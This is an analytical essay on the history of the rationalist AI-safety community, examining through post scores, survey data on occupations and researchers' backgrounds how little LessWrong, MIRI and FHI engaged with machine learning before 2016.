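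That arithmetic assumes a random sample, but this one consists of posts that readers liked. Posts typically scored far lower. The lowest score among the 200 is 44, while fourteen posts taken in date order from a few days in December 2010 and June 2015 have a median score of 14. One of the fourteen, *Friendly AI Research and Taskification* (2010), is about AI, and none is about machine learning (own count, again by title). If practical posts on machine learning attracted few votes, selecting posts by score would leave them out. The sample of 200 also has nothing from 2011 to 2013, when the site was busiest, or from 2015.

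The scores keep changing because people still vote on old posts. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, the user riceissa recorded older scores for all seven of Yudkowsky's posts in the 2010 sample. Each post has gained between 24 and 41 points since. *Undiscriminating Skepticism* went from 99 to 137, and *Conversation Halters* more than doubled, from 38 to 79. A ranking made today therefore partly reflects what readers came to value later. This would probably favour good early posts on machine learning, if there were any, because they would now look far-sighted, so their absence from the top 100 of 2010 is a little more significant.

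Yudkowsky's posts on the same list provide a check that doesn't depend on votes. There are 126 dated between 17 May 2009 and 16 September 2013, leaving out his long series of essays. About six are on AI and none is on machine learning (own count, by title). The AI posts include his reply to a critic who thought it safer to build AI as a tool than as an agent. The closest to machine learning is *Nonparametric Ethics*, which is about ethics but takes its name from a family of statistical methods.

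The list has no entries between September 2013 and July 2016. Most of the AI field adopted deep learning in those years, while LessWrong's founder was hardly posting there. The Alignment Forum dates a wider departure from LessWrong to around 2013 and explains that MIRI by then had enough support for him to work on AI research instead of building a community. These posts therefore reveal little about what he thought of the new systems at the time.

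### What readers picked as their favourites

The 1,503 people who filled in LessWrong's yearly survey for 2014 could name a favourite post. *2014 Survey Results* lists the ten most popular answers.

| Post | What it is about | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| *An Alien God* | evolution, as a designer with no mind and no foresight | 11 |
| *Joy In The Merely Real* | taking pleasure in things that science can explain | 7 |
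| *Dissolving Questions About Disease* | what makes a condition a disease | 7 |
| *Politics Is The Mind Killer* | why politics makes people argue badly | 6 |
| *That Alien Message* | messages from outside the universe | 6 |
| *A Fable Of Science And Politics* | an underground people divided over the colour of the sky | 6 |
| *Belief In Belief* | thinking that one ought to believe something | 5 |
| *Generalizing From One Example* | assuming that other minds are like one's own | 5 |
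| *Schelling Fences On Slippery Slopes* | fixing a limit in advance and keeping to it | 5 |
| *Tsuyoku Naritai* | wanting to become stronger | 5 |

Only *That Alien Message* has much to do with AI. In it, people decode messages from outside their universe and work out a great deal about the senders from very little data. Yudkowsky uses the story to suggest what a far more intelligent mind might do with a few frames of video from our universe. Nobody could build the learner he imagines, so the post fits the broad count, but nothing on the list fits the narrow one.

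The sample is very small. The ten posts got 63 votes in total, equal to about 4 per cent of the number of respondents, so a few voters could have changed the order. The votes also reflect what people had read. Seven of the ten posts are Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2008, which are older than the site, and 28 per cent of respondents said they had read all or almost all of that series. Newer posts had less time to become favourites. *Eight Short Studies On Excuses* isn't on the list, despite its high score.

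The survey also shows that people could worry about AI without wanting to read or write about how it worked. When asked about global catastrophes, 16 per cent of respondents picked unfriendly AI as the main risk, second to engineered pandemics at 21 per cent and just ahead of nuclear war. In the sample of well-rated posts from the same year, 11 per cent were about AI in any form.

### The posts that were about machine learning

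Some posts were about machine learning, and these were of at least three kinds. The first kind predates the site. Yudkowsky wrote *Logical or Connectionist AI?* and a follow-up, *Failure By Analogy*, for Overcoming Bias in November 2008, and LessWrong later took over his essays. *Failure By Analogy* attacks the argument that neural networks are promising because they resemble the brain. Yudkowsky says that copying some features of a thing doesn't reproduce its other abilities unless those features are what produces them.

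These posts are hostile to the enthusiasm for neural networks, but they are about a method that practitioners used, and the rule applies whether or not the writer approves of it. By the tie-break, at least the first belongs in the narrow count, though it falls outside the period from 2009 to 2015. Overcoming Bias had no voting, so the scores on his 2008 essays come from later readers and don't measure how people received the argument when he made it.

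A second kind of post was about statistics. LessWrong's writers strongly preferred Bayesian methods, which start with a probability for each hypothesis and update it as evidence comes in. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, argued that these writers undervalued the alternatives, first in *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists* (2012) and then at greater length in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (February 2014).

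Steinhardt's best example comes from online learning, a branch of machine learning. Suppose you bet on horses and can see everyone else's bets before you place your own. You know nothing about horses, and a billion other people are betting. Steinhardt points out that, after a fairly small number of races, you can still guarantee to do almost as well as the best of them.

One method is to give every other bettor the same weight at the start and to spread your money according to the weighted average of their bets. After each race you shrink the weights of those who lost, by more if they lost more. Bad bettors soon hardly count. If nobody can lose more than one unit in a race, the standard result is that a well-chosen rate of shrinking keeps

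your total loss ≤ the best bettor's total loss + √((T / 2) × ln N),

where T is the number of races and N is the number of other bettors. With a billion bettors and 10,000 races, the last term is about 322 units, or 0.03 per race. The number of bettors hardly matters, because only its logarithm enters the formula. The guarantee also needs no assumption about how the horses behave. They could be the same every day, or somebody could be fixing the races to ruin you. A Bayesian who starts with a poor set of hypotheses has no such protection.

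This post was about machine learning, and it challenged one of LessWrong readers' favourite beliefs. It clearly belongs in the narrow count. The post is in neither block for 2014, so it scored no more than 75 points. If it scored above 53, it falls between ranks 51 and 100, which the sample leaves out, and a fuller count would have found at least one narrow post. Steinhardt later wrote more papers than anyone else in the tool alignment group that Kirchner and colleagues identified.

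The third kind of post took the brain as its model. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (June 2015) drew on neuroscience and machine learning to argue that the brain is mostly one general learning system. Cannell contrasted this with the view that evolution built the brain as a collection of specialised parts, a view popular in evolutionary psychology and in the research on human biases that LessWrong grew out of.

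Cannell thought the two views of the brain lead to very different expectations about AI. If the brain is a collection of specialised tricks, engineers would have to discover them one at a time, and there would be little reason to expect a single learning method to replace them, even with more data and a bigger machine. If the brain is a general learner, studying it is a good way to find out how to build one, and deep learning may already be the right approach. The resulting AI would also be more like a human than LessWrong's writers tended to assume, because training would shape both, and this changes which dangers to prepare for.

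One commenter on *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* complained that Cannell hadn't dealt with the evidence that the brain has specialised parts. Different regions do different jobs, and their locations are much the same from person to person and even across species. Damage to some regions causes particular disabilities, such as being unable to recognise faces, and patients often don't fully recover. Many mammals can also do complicated things straight after birth, before they have had time to learn much.

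These are fair objections to the idea that the brain starts out blank. They are weaker against a milder version, in which evolution provides the wiring and some useful instincts, and general learning does the rest. Who was right doesn't affect a count of topics. Cannell's post is about a learning system that exists, so it goes in the narrow count for the same reason as Sotala's 2015 paper on concepts. Sotala's posts on concepts also came out in 2015, so among the cases named here, that was the busiest year for machine learning on LessWrong, as it was on FHI's list.

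### The flood of 2022

AI became LessWrong's main subject several years after 2015. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) gives the first topic figures that LessWrong published, using six broad tags: rationality, AI, world modelling, world optimisation, community and practical. During 2021, no tag covered more than 30 per cent of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while most other subjects held steady, and AI soon filled most of the front page.

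The post attributes this partly to two gloomy essays by Yudkowsky and partly to the appearance of PaLM, a language model, and DALL-E 2, an image generator, both built with deep learning. People from new training programmes for researchers also began to write about their work. These figures come from tags, which have the faults described above, but hindsight is less of a problem because by 2022 people were tagging posts as they appeared.

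The rise therefore came six years after the date critics usually give for the change at MIRI and FHI. But a reader commenting on the post, who had been there since the beginning and came mainly for the AI posts, saw a "mostly unresolved" disconnect between LessWrong and mainstream machine learning, though he thought things were improving. He traced it to the founding essays of 2007 and 2008. At that time, he wrote, people in AI disagreed about whether the brain's methods were efficient and simple enough to copy. Those who thought they weren't turned to formal mathematics, and he put Yudkowsky among them because of Yudkowsky's interest in evolutionary psychology. In his view, the essays' assumptions about the brain "have not aged well in the era of DL". This is one reader's reconstruction, and it is close to Cannell's 2015 argument, but it would explain why a site so interested in minds published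 so little about machine learning.

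## Surveys of occupation and the training of researchers

About 3 per cent of the people who took LessWrong's yearly surveys worked in AI, and that share didn't rise as deep learning took off. But the surveys don't fit Oren Etzioni's remark that those who feared AI were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Most respondents had technical occupations, most often programming, and in every survey from 2011 on, slightly more people were in AI than in philosophy.

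| Profession | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43 (3.9%) | 39 (3.3%) | 47 (2.9%) | 42 (2.8%) | 79 (3.5%) |
| Other academic computing | see next row | 72 (6.0%) | 107 (6.5%) | 106 (7.1%) | 156 (7.0%) |
| Practical computing | 366 (33.6%), probably both kinds | 344 (28.8%) | 505 (30.9%) | 477 (31.7%) | 681 (30.5%) |
| Mathematics | 15 (1.4%) | 109 (9.1%) | 139 (8.5%) | 121 (8.1%) | 147 (6.6%) |
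| Statistics | 14 (1.3%) | not given | 23 (1.4%) | not given | not given |
| Philosophy | 39 (3.6%) | 36 (3.0%) | 41 (2.5%) | 36 (2.4%) | 54 (2.4%) |
| All respondents | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 |

(The percentages for 2011 to 2014 are shares of all respondents, worked out from the published counts. Those for 2016 are shares of the roughly 2,230 people who answered the question about profession. The first survey, in 2009, had 166 respondents, and its published summary leaves out occupation.)

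Among respondents in 2014, practical programmers outnumbered people in AI 11 to 1. Those two groups and academic computer scientists together made up 42 per cent of respondents. The readership was very technical, but most of the technical readers were in fields that didn't require knowing how to train a classifier.

### Did the share in AI fall?

The number of people in AI hardly changed between the 2011 and 2014 surveys, but their share fell from 3.9 to 2.8 per cent because more people took the survey in 2014. The 2014 survey had 42 people in AI, and would have had about 59 if the share had stayed at its 2011 level.

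The usual test of whether such a gap could be luck treats the two surveys as separate random samples, and supposes that the true share never changed. It then divides the gap by the typical size of gaps that chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and p is the share in both surveys combined (85 of 2,593, or 3.3 per cent). The gap is 1.15 percentage points and the typical chance gap, or standard error, is 0.71, so z is about 1.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Researchers usually want a z of 1.96, which chance produces one time in twenty, before they take a difference seriously. A test for a steady decline over all four years gives a similar result, with a z of 1.7.

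However, the surveys were not separate samples. According to *2014 Survey Results*, 757 of that year's respondents had taken an earlier survey. Somebody who worked in AI in both 2011 and 2014 raises the share in both years, so repeat respondents make the two surveys more alike, and any gap that remains is harder to put down to luck. If m people took both surveys and gave the same profession each time, the square of the standard error shrinks by

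2m × p(1 − p) / (n₁ × n₂).

With 300 such people, z would be about 1.85, and with about 400 it would reach 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Nobody seems to have published the actual number of people, so the fall may or may not be statistically significant.

The change in categories after 2011 is a bigger problem. *2011 Survey Results* reports 15 mathematicians, and a year later there were 109. LessWrong surely didn't gain that many in a year. The 2011 survey also had 174 people in "the hard sciences", or 16 per cent. In 2012, mathematicians, physicists and people in other hard sciences together also made up 16 per cent, which suggests that many mathematicians had chosen the broader category the year before. Some of the 43 people "involved in AI" in 2011 may likewise have chosen "other academic computing" once it was an option.

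Starting from 2012 avoids this problem, because the categories for computing stayed the same from then on. The share in AI fell by half a percentage point from 2012 to 2014, which is well within what chance would produce (z = 0.7).

There is therefore no good evidence that people in AI became rarer on LessWrong. But they didn't become noticeably more common either, at a time when machine learning was taking over the field. Using the usual 95 per cent margin of error, the change from 2011 to 2014 was somewhere between a fall of 2.6 points and a rise of 0.3. (All of this assumes that people in AI were as willing as anyone else to fill in a very long questionnaire, which no test can check.)

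Most of the small recovery to 3.5 per cent in the 2016 survey could be due to how the percentage was calculated. It leaves out about 850 of the 3,083 respondents, who didn't answer the question about profession. Calculated the same way, the 2014 figure is 2.9 per cent, and the difference is again within the range of chance (z is about 1.0). The organisers had also set out to reach the "diaspora", people who had left LessWrong for other blogs and communities, so this was partly a different population. The survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016, too soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol for many people to have changed careers because of it.

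The published rows for 2016 add up to about 60 people fewer than the percentages imply. Some of the missing people may be statisticians, since the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* lists statistics among the professions.

### What "AI" meant on the form

The surveys asked about AI, which is a broader field than machine learning. People who proved theorems about AIXI could tick the AI box, as could MIRI's own researchers, whose interest in machine learning is in dispute. A high figure would therefore have been weak evidence for the defence.

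The form could also miss people who used machine learning every day. An engineer who trained a company's spam filter might well have chosen practical computing, and a researcher in learning theory might have chosen mathematics or statistics. If one in twenty of the 477 people who chose practical computing in 2014 worked mainly on machine learning, that would be 24 people, more than half as many as in the AI row. The surveys don't show whether this was so, and the share who worked on machine learning could have been higher or lower than 2.8 per cent.

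Students also make the 2014 profession figures harder to interpret. There were 553 of them, or 37 per cent of respondents. The published rows for profession add up to 1,443, so at most 60 people left the question blank. Even if all 60 were students, the other 493 students gave more than a third of the answers. An undergraduate who hoped to go into AI could be one of the 42.

The published results on education give the level of respondents' degrees but not the subject, so they don't show how much machine learning respondents knew. In 2014, 105 respondents had a PhD (7.0 per cent) and 278 had a master's as their highest degree (18.5 per cent). In 2011 the figures were 6.0 and 16.1 per cent. Respondents were well educated, especially given that half of those in 2014 were 26 or younger.

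### Most respondents didn't write posts

The survey mostly describes LessWrong's readers. In 2014, 35.1 per cent of respondents were lurkers, who read the site without an account, and another 14.7 per cent had registered but never written anything. Only 6.8 per cent had posted in Main, the section for more polished articles, and another 13.8 per cent had posted in Discussion, the less formal one. The median karma, or points awarded by other users, was zero among respondents who reported it.

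If people in AI posted as often as everyone else, about three of the 42 had written for Main, and about nine had posted in either section. Three people could still have written a great deal. A few prolific authors produced a large part of what LessWrong published, and one machine learning researcher among them would have mattered more than 30 among the lurkers. (Asked in 2012 to describe the site in 140 characters, one respondent wrote that it had social-skills philosophers and AI theorists who didn't notice each other.)

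The raw answers to the 2009 to 2014 surveys are online, except those of people who asked for privacy, so anyone can check whether people in AI posted more or scored higher than others. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest attempt is in a comment on *2011 Survey Results*, where a reader combined people's karma, time in the community and the share of Yudkowsky's essays they had read into a single measure of how closely they were tied to LessWrong, and compared it with the answers of 822 respondents. People with closer ties expected the singularity sooner and were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the main threat to humanity. But the reader skipped some background questions with many categories and reported nothing about profession.

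Brain Preservation Foundation split the 2016 survey answers by profession, but only to study interest in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. People who worked with computers were more interested than biologists, neuroscientists and statisticians. Posting could be broken down by profession just as easily.

A comparison for any single year would probably be inconclusive, though. If people in AI were no more likely than others to post in Main, six or more in a group of 42 would still have done so by chance about 6 per cent of the time. A researcher who found six, double the expected number, could not be confident that the difference was real. Pooling the years would help less than it seems, because many of the same people, especially the writers, would appear more than once. In 2012, about three-quarters of those who had posted in Main had taken the previous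 year's survey, while about three-quarters of the lurkers had not.

A more interesting use of the files would be to test Etzioni's remark directly. He was talking about people who feared AI, but the table covers everyone who took the survey, including those who were more worried about pandemics. In 2014, 244 people named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. The published summary doesn't give their professions, which would show whether they were less technical than the other respondents.

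### FHI's conference in January 2011

FHI's first conference on AI drew a much larger share of people from the field. Sandberg and Bostrom polled the attendees informally and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They collected 35 forms and put the response rate at about 41 per cent, which implies that roughly 85 people could have answered.

| Main field of work | People | Share of the 35 |
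|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics | 8 | 23% |
| Computer science and engineering | 8 | 23% |
| Philosophy | 6 | 17% |
| Other fields, or no field given | 13 | 37% |

The other fields included neuroscience, physics, psychology, literature, sustainable development and business. AI Impacts, a research project on when advanced AI may arrive, gives 22 per cent for each of the first two groups in its summary, *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, but 8 out of 35 is 22.9 per cent.

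Nearly half of the respondents therefore worked in some kind of computing, and more came from AI than from philosophy, even though philosophers had organised the conference. The group doesn't seem to have been cut off from the field. But only 35 people answered. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share in AI and robotics could have been anywhere from about 12 to 39 per cent. They weren't a random sample, and about 50 people didn't answer. The share among everyone there was about 9 per cent if none of those 50 worked in AI, and about 68 per cent if all of them did.

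Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking the results with a "large grain of salt", because the attendees were self-selected and some had come in groups whose members probably thought alike. The poll is also weak evidence about who worked at FHI, since a small institute can invite AI researchers without employing any.

The answers give some idea of what these people expected. Respondents to the poll named a milestone that would mean human-level AI was no more than five years away. Of the 24 answers listed, 10 involve emulating a brain or matching an animal such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey (own count). None uses the term "machine learning". The two closest are about a system that gradually learns to tell particular objects apart and about general, flexible ways of representing the world. The poll took place nearly two years before a deep network won the image recognition contest, so it would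 be unfair to expect anyone to have named machine learning.

Most of them expected the first human-level AI to draw on the human brain to some degree. Of the 32 people who answered that question, 8 expected a copy of a human brain, 12 expected something substantially inspired by one, and 12 expected something completely artificial. A design inspired by the brain could easily be a neural network, but the form had no question about that.

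Sandberg and Bostrom also compared people from different fields. They found no significant differences between AI researchers, other computer scientists, philosophers and the rest in their views on who would build advanced AI, what kind it would be or how it would turn out. This result neither supports nor refutes the assumption, often made by critics, that anyone who understood the technology would have been less worried. With groups of six and eight people, a test could detect only very strong disagreement, and AI researchers who found the subject silly presumably didn't attend.

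### What the researchers had trained in

The surveys recorded what LessWrong's readers did for a living, but a research institute's output depends more on whom it employs. The list below covers only the three full-time researchers MIRI had in 2014 and the six FHI researchers whose work on AI or brain emulation the sections above describe. Someone counts as trained in machine learning if, before joining, they had studied it for a degree, held a job in which it was their main work, or published research on a learning method.

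| Researcher | Institute | Background | Trained in machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | self-taught, no degree | No |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | mathematics | No |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | computer science, then software engineering at Google | No |
| Nick Bostrom | FHI | philosophy, with earlier study of computational neuroscience | Borderline |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | mathematics | No |
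| Daniel Dewey | FHI | computer science, then software engineering at Google | No |
| Eric Drexler | FHI | engineering and nanotechnology | No |
| Anders Sandberg | FHI | computational neuroscience | Yes |
| Owain Evans | FHI | philosophy, with a doctorate at MIT on programs that infer preferences | Yes |

(Own count, from degrees, earlier jobs and earlier publications.)

By this rule, none of MIRI's three researchers had trained in machine learning, and two of FHI's six had. A generous reading would also count Bostrom, making it three of six, because he studied computational neuroscience, which deals with how networks of neurons learn. The "no" entries are less certain than the others. A computer science degree may include a course on machine learning, and a software engineer at Google may have used it without writing about it, so a full CV could change the entry for Soares or Dewey. It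 is unlikely to show that either was a specialist.

MIRI's new researchers in 2015 were mostly mathematicians too. The clearest exception was Jessica Taylor, who came from computer science at Stanford and wrote the machine learning agenda a year later. MIRI's research associates are harder to count because the title covered people whose main work was elsewhere. One of them, Armstrong, is already in the table under FHI.

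This supports a different version of Etzioni's complaint from the one he made. Only two of the nine, Bostrom and Evans, were mainly philosophers by training, and Evans was also one of the two who had trained in machine learning. Four had a background in mathematics or computer science and could presumably have learned to train a neural network in a few months. The gap was specifically in machine learning, and at MIRI it followed from the kind of work on offer. In his guide for would-be researchers, Soares asked for logic, set theory and probability, so applicants would mostly have been good at those.

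At least at FHI, researchers' training was a poor guide to what they wrote. Two people there had training in machine learning, but only Evans wrote about it in these years. The one narrow paper in FHI's archive came from Armstrong, a mathematician.

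## Were the exceptions central figures or a periphery?

Most of the people whom defenders name as exceptions were insiders at MIRI or FHI. Seven of ten common examples had a research post at one of the institutes before 2016 or wrote at least two works on its publication list. But none of the ten ran either institute, and all their practical work on machine learning there dates from 2014 or 2015.

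### Tests that a reader can check

Calling somebody "central" is often just an impression, so it helps to set criteria first. A central figure might have held a research position at an institute, written many of the works on its list, or done work on learning that MIRI cited in its 2014 agenda. LessWrong had no research positions, so the closest equivalent there is whether readers upvoted someone's writing.

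The most important test of the critics' claim is whether the person had a say in what other people worked on. A director who cares about machine learning can redirect a whole institute, while a researcher with the same interest may only write a paper. This test is also the hardest to apply, because private advice leaves few records.

| Person | Main role by the end of 2015 | Entries on MIRI's list | Works on learning (narrow, then broad only) | Say over research |
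|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | doctoral student in learning theory who worked with MIRI from 2012 | 5 | 0, 0 | co-led a forecasting project |
| Jessica Taylor | MIRI research fellow from late summer 2015 | 2 | 0, 1 | none until 2016 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | doctoral student at Stanford | 0 | 0, 0 | advised MIRI's director |
| Daniel Dewey | FHI researcher | 1 | 1, 1 | none on record |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI researcher and MIRI research associate | 5 | 1, 1 | none on record |
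| Kaj Sotala | MIRI research associate | 7 | 1, 0 | none on record |
| Bill Hibbard | scientist at the University of Wisconsin | 3 | 0, 2 | none on record |
| Owain Evans | FHI researcher | 0 | 4, 0 | none on record |
| Shane Legg | co-founder of DeepMind | 0 | 0, 0 | none on record |
| Jacob Cannell | writer on LessWrong | 0 | 0, 0 | none on record |

(Own count, to the end of 2015. The column on learning covers MIRI's and FHI's lists together.)

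Seven works on the two lists fall within the narrow count, and each has Sotala, Dewey, Armstrong or Evans as an author. Evans did three of them at MIT. The other four came out in 2014 or 2015.

Some of these people look quite important by number of entries. Forty-seven people wrote the 84 articles on MIRI's list up to 2015, and only ten have five or more entries (own count). Benja Fallenstein has the most, with 18, followed by Yudkowsky with 17 and Soares with 13. Sotala comes sixth, and Christiano and Armstrong tie with Bostrom for eighth place.

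In the agenda, however, Soares and Fallenstein cite eight works on learning, and only one, Legg and Hutter's paper on measuring intelligence, is by anyone in the table. AI Watch, a website that tracks people and organisations in AI safety, lists Legg under DeepMind but not under either institute. So MIRI was using an outsider's theory of learning and did not cite its own associates' work on the subject.

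Steinhardt and Cannell wrote LessWrong posts that were clearly about machine learning. Steinhardt's defence of rival statistical methods didn't reach the top 50 posts for 2014, and there is no sign that either man had any control over the site.

### What the insiders worked on

A defender would probably be most tempted to cite Christiano. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematics of what programs can learn from data, in 2017. He then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He had also attended MIRI's first research workshop, with Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, according to MIRI (2017). *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first workshop in the series to November 2012.

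But what he did at MIRI was logic. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent theory rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In *Definability of "Truth" in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the four people from the workshop looked for a way round this with probabilities instead of plain truth and falsehood. They wanted a system P such that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

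if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Such a system has access to its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly. For example, a sentence G might mean "P(G) is less than one half". If P(G) were below one half, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above one half, the system would assign probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be exactly one half. This creates no paradox because the rule never requires the system to assign probability 1 to a statement of P(G)'s exact value.

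Nothing in this system learns from data. Christiano's other four entries to 2015 are a report on reasoning about mathematics without knowing everything that follows from it, the paper on reflective oracles, and two papers on the prisoner's dilemma, both by the same six authors. Neither count includes any of these five entries. In October 2013 the funder Holden Karnofsky asked what Christiano was doing. Muehlhauser answered that Christiano was developing the mathematics from the workshop, had just given a talk on it at Harvard, and was writing it up for a journal (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*).

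From August 2014 Christiano also led AI Impacts with Katja Grace, but that project was about forecasting. On this evidence, he was an insider, but before 2016 he helped MIRI with logic and forecasts, and he may have strengthened its turn towards logic.

He wasn't the only one whose publications didn't match his skills. Herreshoff gained a background in machine learning during five years as a software engineer at Google, before joining MIRI's staff in 2017, but his four entries up to 2015 are on logic and cooperation. Harri Valpola, a Finnish specialist in neural networks, co-wrote a 2012 paper with Sotala about merging uploaded minds. Armstrong, at FHI, was the reverse case. He wrote the paper on varying policies, but the Lifeboat Foundation's short profile, *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*, describes his research there as covering decision theory, the risks and possibilities of AI, the future of intelligent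 life, and reasoning about one's own place in the world.

Jessica Taylor is the best example of an insider who changed what MIRI worked on. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave Evans, at FHI, $227,212 to develop programs that learn people's preferences from data, even though people are often irrational. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* says he would do this with Taylor, who was to become a MIRI research fellow at the end of that summer. The institute also gave MIRI $250,000 to work on the problems in its own research agenda. So by mid-2015 an outside funder was giving nearly as much to one project on learning, shared by FHI and MIRI researchers, as to MIRI's whole agenda.

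A year later Taylor was leading the machine learning agenda, and half of MIRI's research team was going to work on it, according to MIRI (2016). But by July 2017, less than a year after announcing the agenda, MIRI was scaling it back. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left, and Andrew Critch had taken leave. This suggests that one or two researchers could redirect much of such a small institute's research, and that MIRI's interest in machine learning was not yet strong enough to survive their departure.

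### The meeting of October 2013

MIRI's leaders had heard the case for paying more attention to machine learning well before they hired Taylor. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI's published summary (2014) describes Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He now runs the AI company Anthropic, but at the time only Steinhardt was working in computer science.

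Karnofsky opened by saying that the three visitors kept telling one another how bad some of MIRI's strategy was. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also wasn't convinced that engineers had to design safety in from the start, and thought more technical work on safety would let them add it later.

Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but he didn't conclude that MIRI should study such systems. He compared the problem to writing autopilot software, where engineers who need firm guarantees choose a different design from those who just want something that works. This is strong evidence that he expected machine learning to matter but preferred to work on something else.

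To find out how far the preference went, Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a program inside a Friendly AI if Google had built it in 10 or 20 years from something like a neural network and it could see as well as a person. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the program only formed beliefs about the world. He was more nervous about programs that learn which actions to take, especially if those actions included rewriting their own code. He was fine with the statistical learning of the day, but would have been much more worried about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

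The deeper disagreement was over what testing can show. If a system has passed n tests and failed none, a classic rule due to Laplace puts the chance that it fails the next one at

1 / (n + 2),

or about one in a thousand after 1,000 passes. Yudkowsky said he would trust a figure like that if the next test really was like the earlier ones. But a superintelligent system would be in situations that no test had covered, and it might change its own code. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to work for human-level AI.

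Yudkowsky also described an AI that fills the universe with smiling faces instead of making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible, but they evidently didn't persuade MIRI, whose agenda a year later included a similar example about smiling dolls.

MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) summarises another long meeting that Karnofsky held with the institute on 16 January 2014. Steinhardt tried again on 21 January, in a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published. He said he didn't think decision theory was likely to be relevant to AI safety, and suggested starting from present systems and working up through harder ones. He especially wanted people to learn how to turn a vague wish about a program's behaviour into a precise specification that they could check.

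Muehlhauser partly agreed. He thought that program synthesis, in which software writes a program to meet a specification, might be more useful than decision theory. He also admitted that Steinhardt's way of presenting the problem might not lead researchers to the topics that Yudkowsky considered useful. When Muehlhauser asked about better methods of learning concepts, Steinhardt said that machine learning was already pretty good at this and that lots of people were working on it. He was keener on tools that would let people see why a system made its predictions. (The only narrow paper on MIRI's list, which came out a year later, is about learning concepts.)

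In March MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Fallenstein and Soares, who were writing papers together on Friendly AI theory. In December it published an agenda with decision theory as one of its six topics.

These meetings show that MIRI sought out criticism from someone trained in machine learning and published it even when it was unflattering. They also make it very hard to argue that MIRI's leaders were unaware of the field. But they add nothing to MIRI's output, and there is no sign that they changed its plans for 2014. Steinhardt had access to MIRI's leaders, but that doesn't mean he had a say in their decisions. Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell, describes him and Amodei as its own scientific advisers, not MIRI's.

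### How it looked from a deep learning laboratory

David Krueger, the memoirist who chose deep learning in one afternoon, was already worried that AI might lead to human extinction when he began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013. Montreal was then one of the best places in the world to study deep learning. He expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would look forward to AI replacing humanity, or wouldn't really have thought about it, and he found that most hadn't thought about it. When he told his colleagues over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

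*Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's open letter led to open discussion of the subject. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the group an article that criticised the letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 messages, of which Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio 11.

For a long time Krueger believed he was the first person to go into AI mainly because he feared extinction, but he later found out Owain Evans had done so a couple of years before him. If a student who was actively looking for such people could make that mistake, there can't have been many of them. But he was looking from Montreal, and Steinhardt at Stanford might have given a higher estimate. Krueger is also writing about a decade later, though he reproduces his main email from the time, which makes that part of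 his account more reliable.

That email mentions a series of interviews about risks from AI on LessWrong's wiki. Krueger recognised four of the interviewees as machine learning researchers: Larry Wasserman, Michael Littman, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg. Like the meetings at MIRI, these interviews by LessWrong's users were contact between the community and researchers in the field, but being interviewed didn't make any of the four a member of the community.

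Krueger's experience suggests that the neglect was mutual. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, began speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, and deep learning researchers around Krueger dismissed him as part of the old logic-based school. Open Philanthropy likewise reports that mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to the risk before the open letter. This helps explain why MIRI and FHI had so few people to recruit, but not why they wrote so little about machine learning themselves, since they didn't need the field's approval to read its papers.

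### The case that insiders brought about the change

A defender can use these careers to argue that the turn towards machine learning came from within. MIRI arranged to hire Taylor in 2015, months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and within about a year she was leading half of its researchers. Evans was at FHI with funding to study how programs could learn preferences. While at FHI, Dewey helped write the list of research priorities that went with the open letter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a later version of that list, names FHI on its title page.

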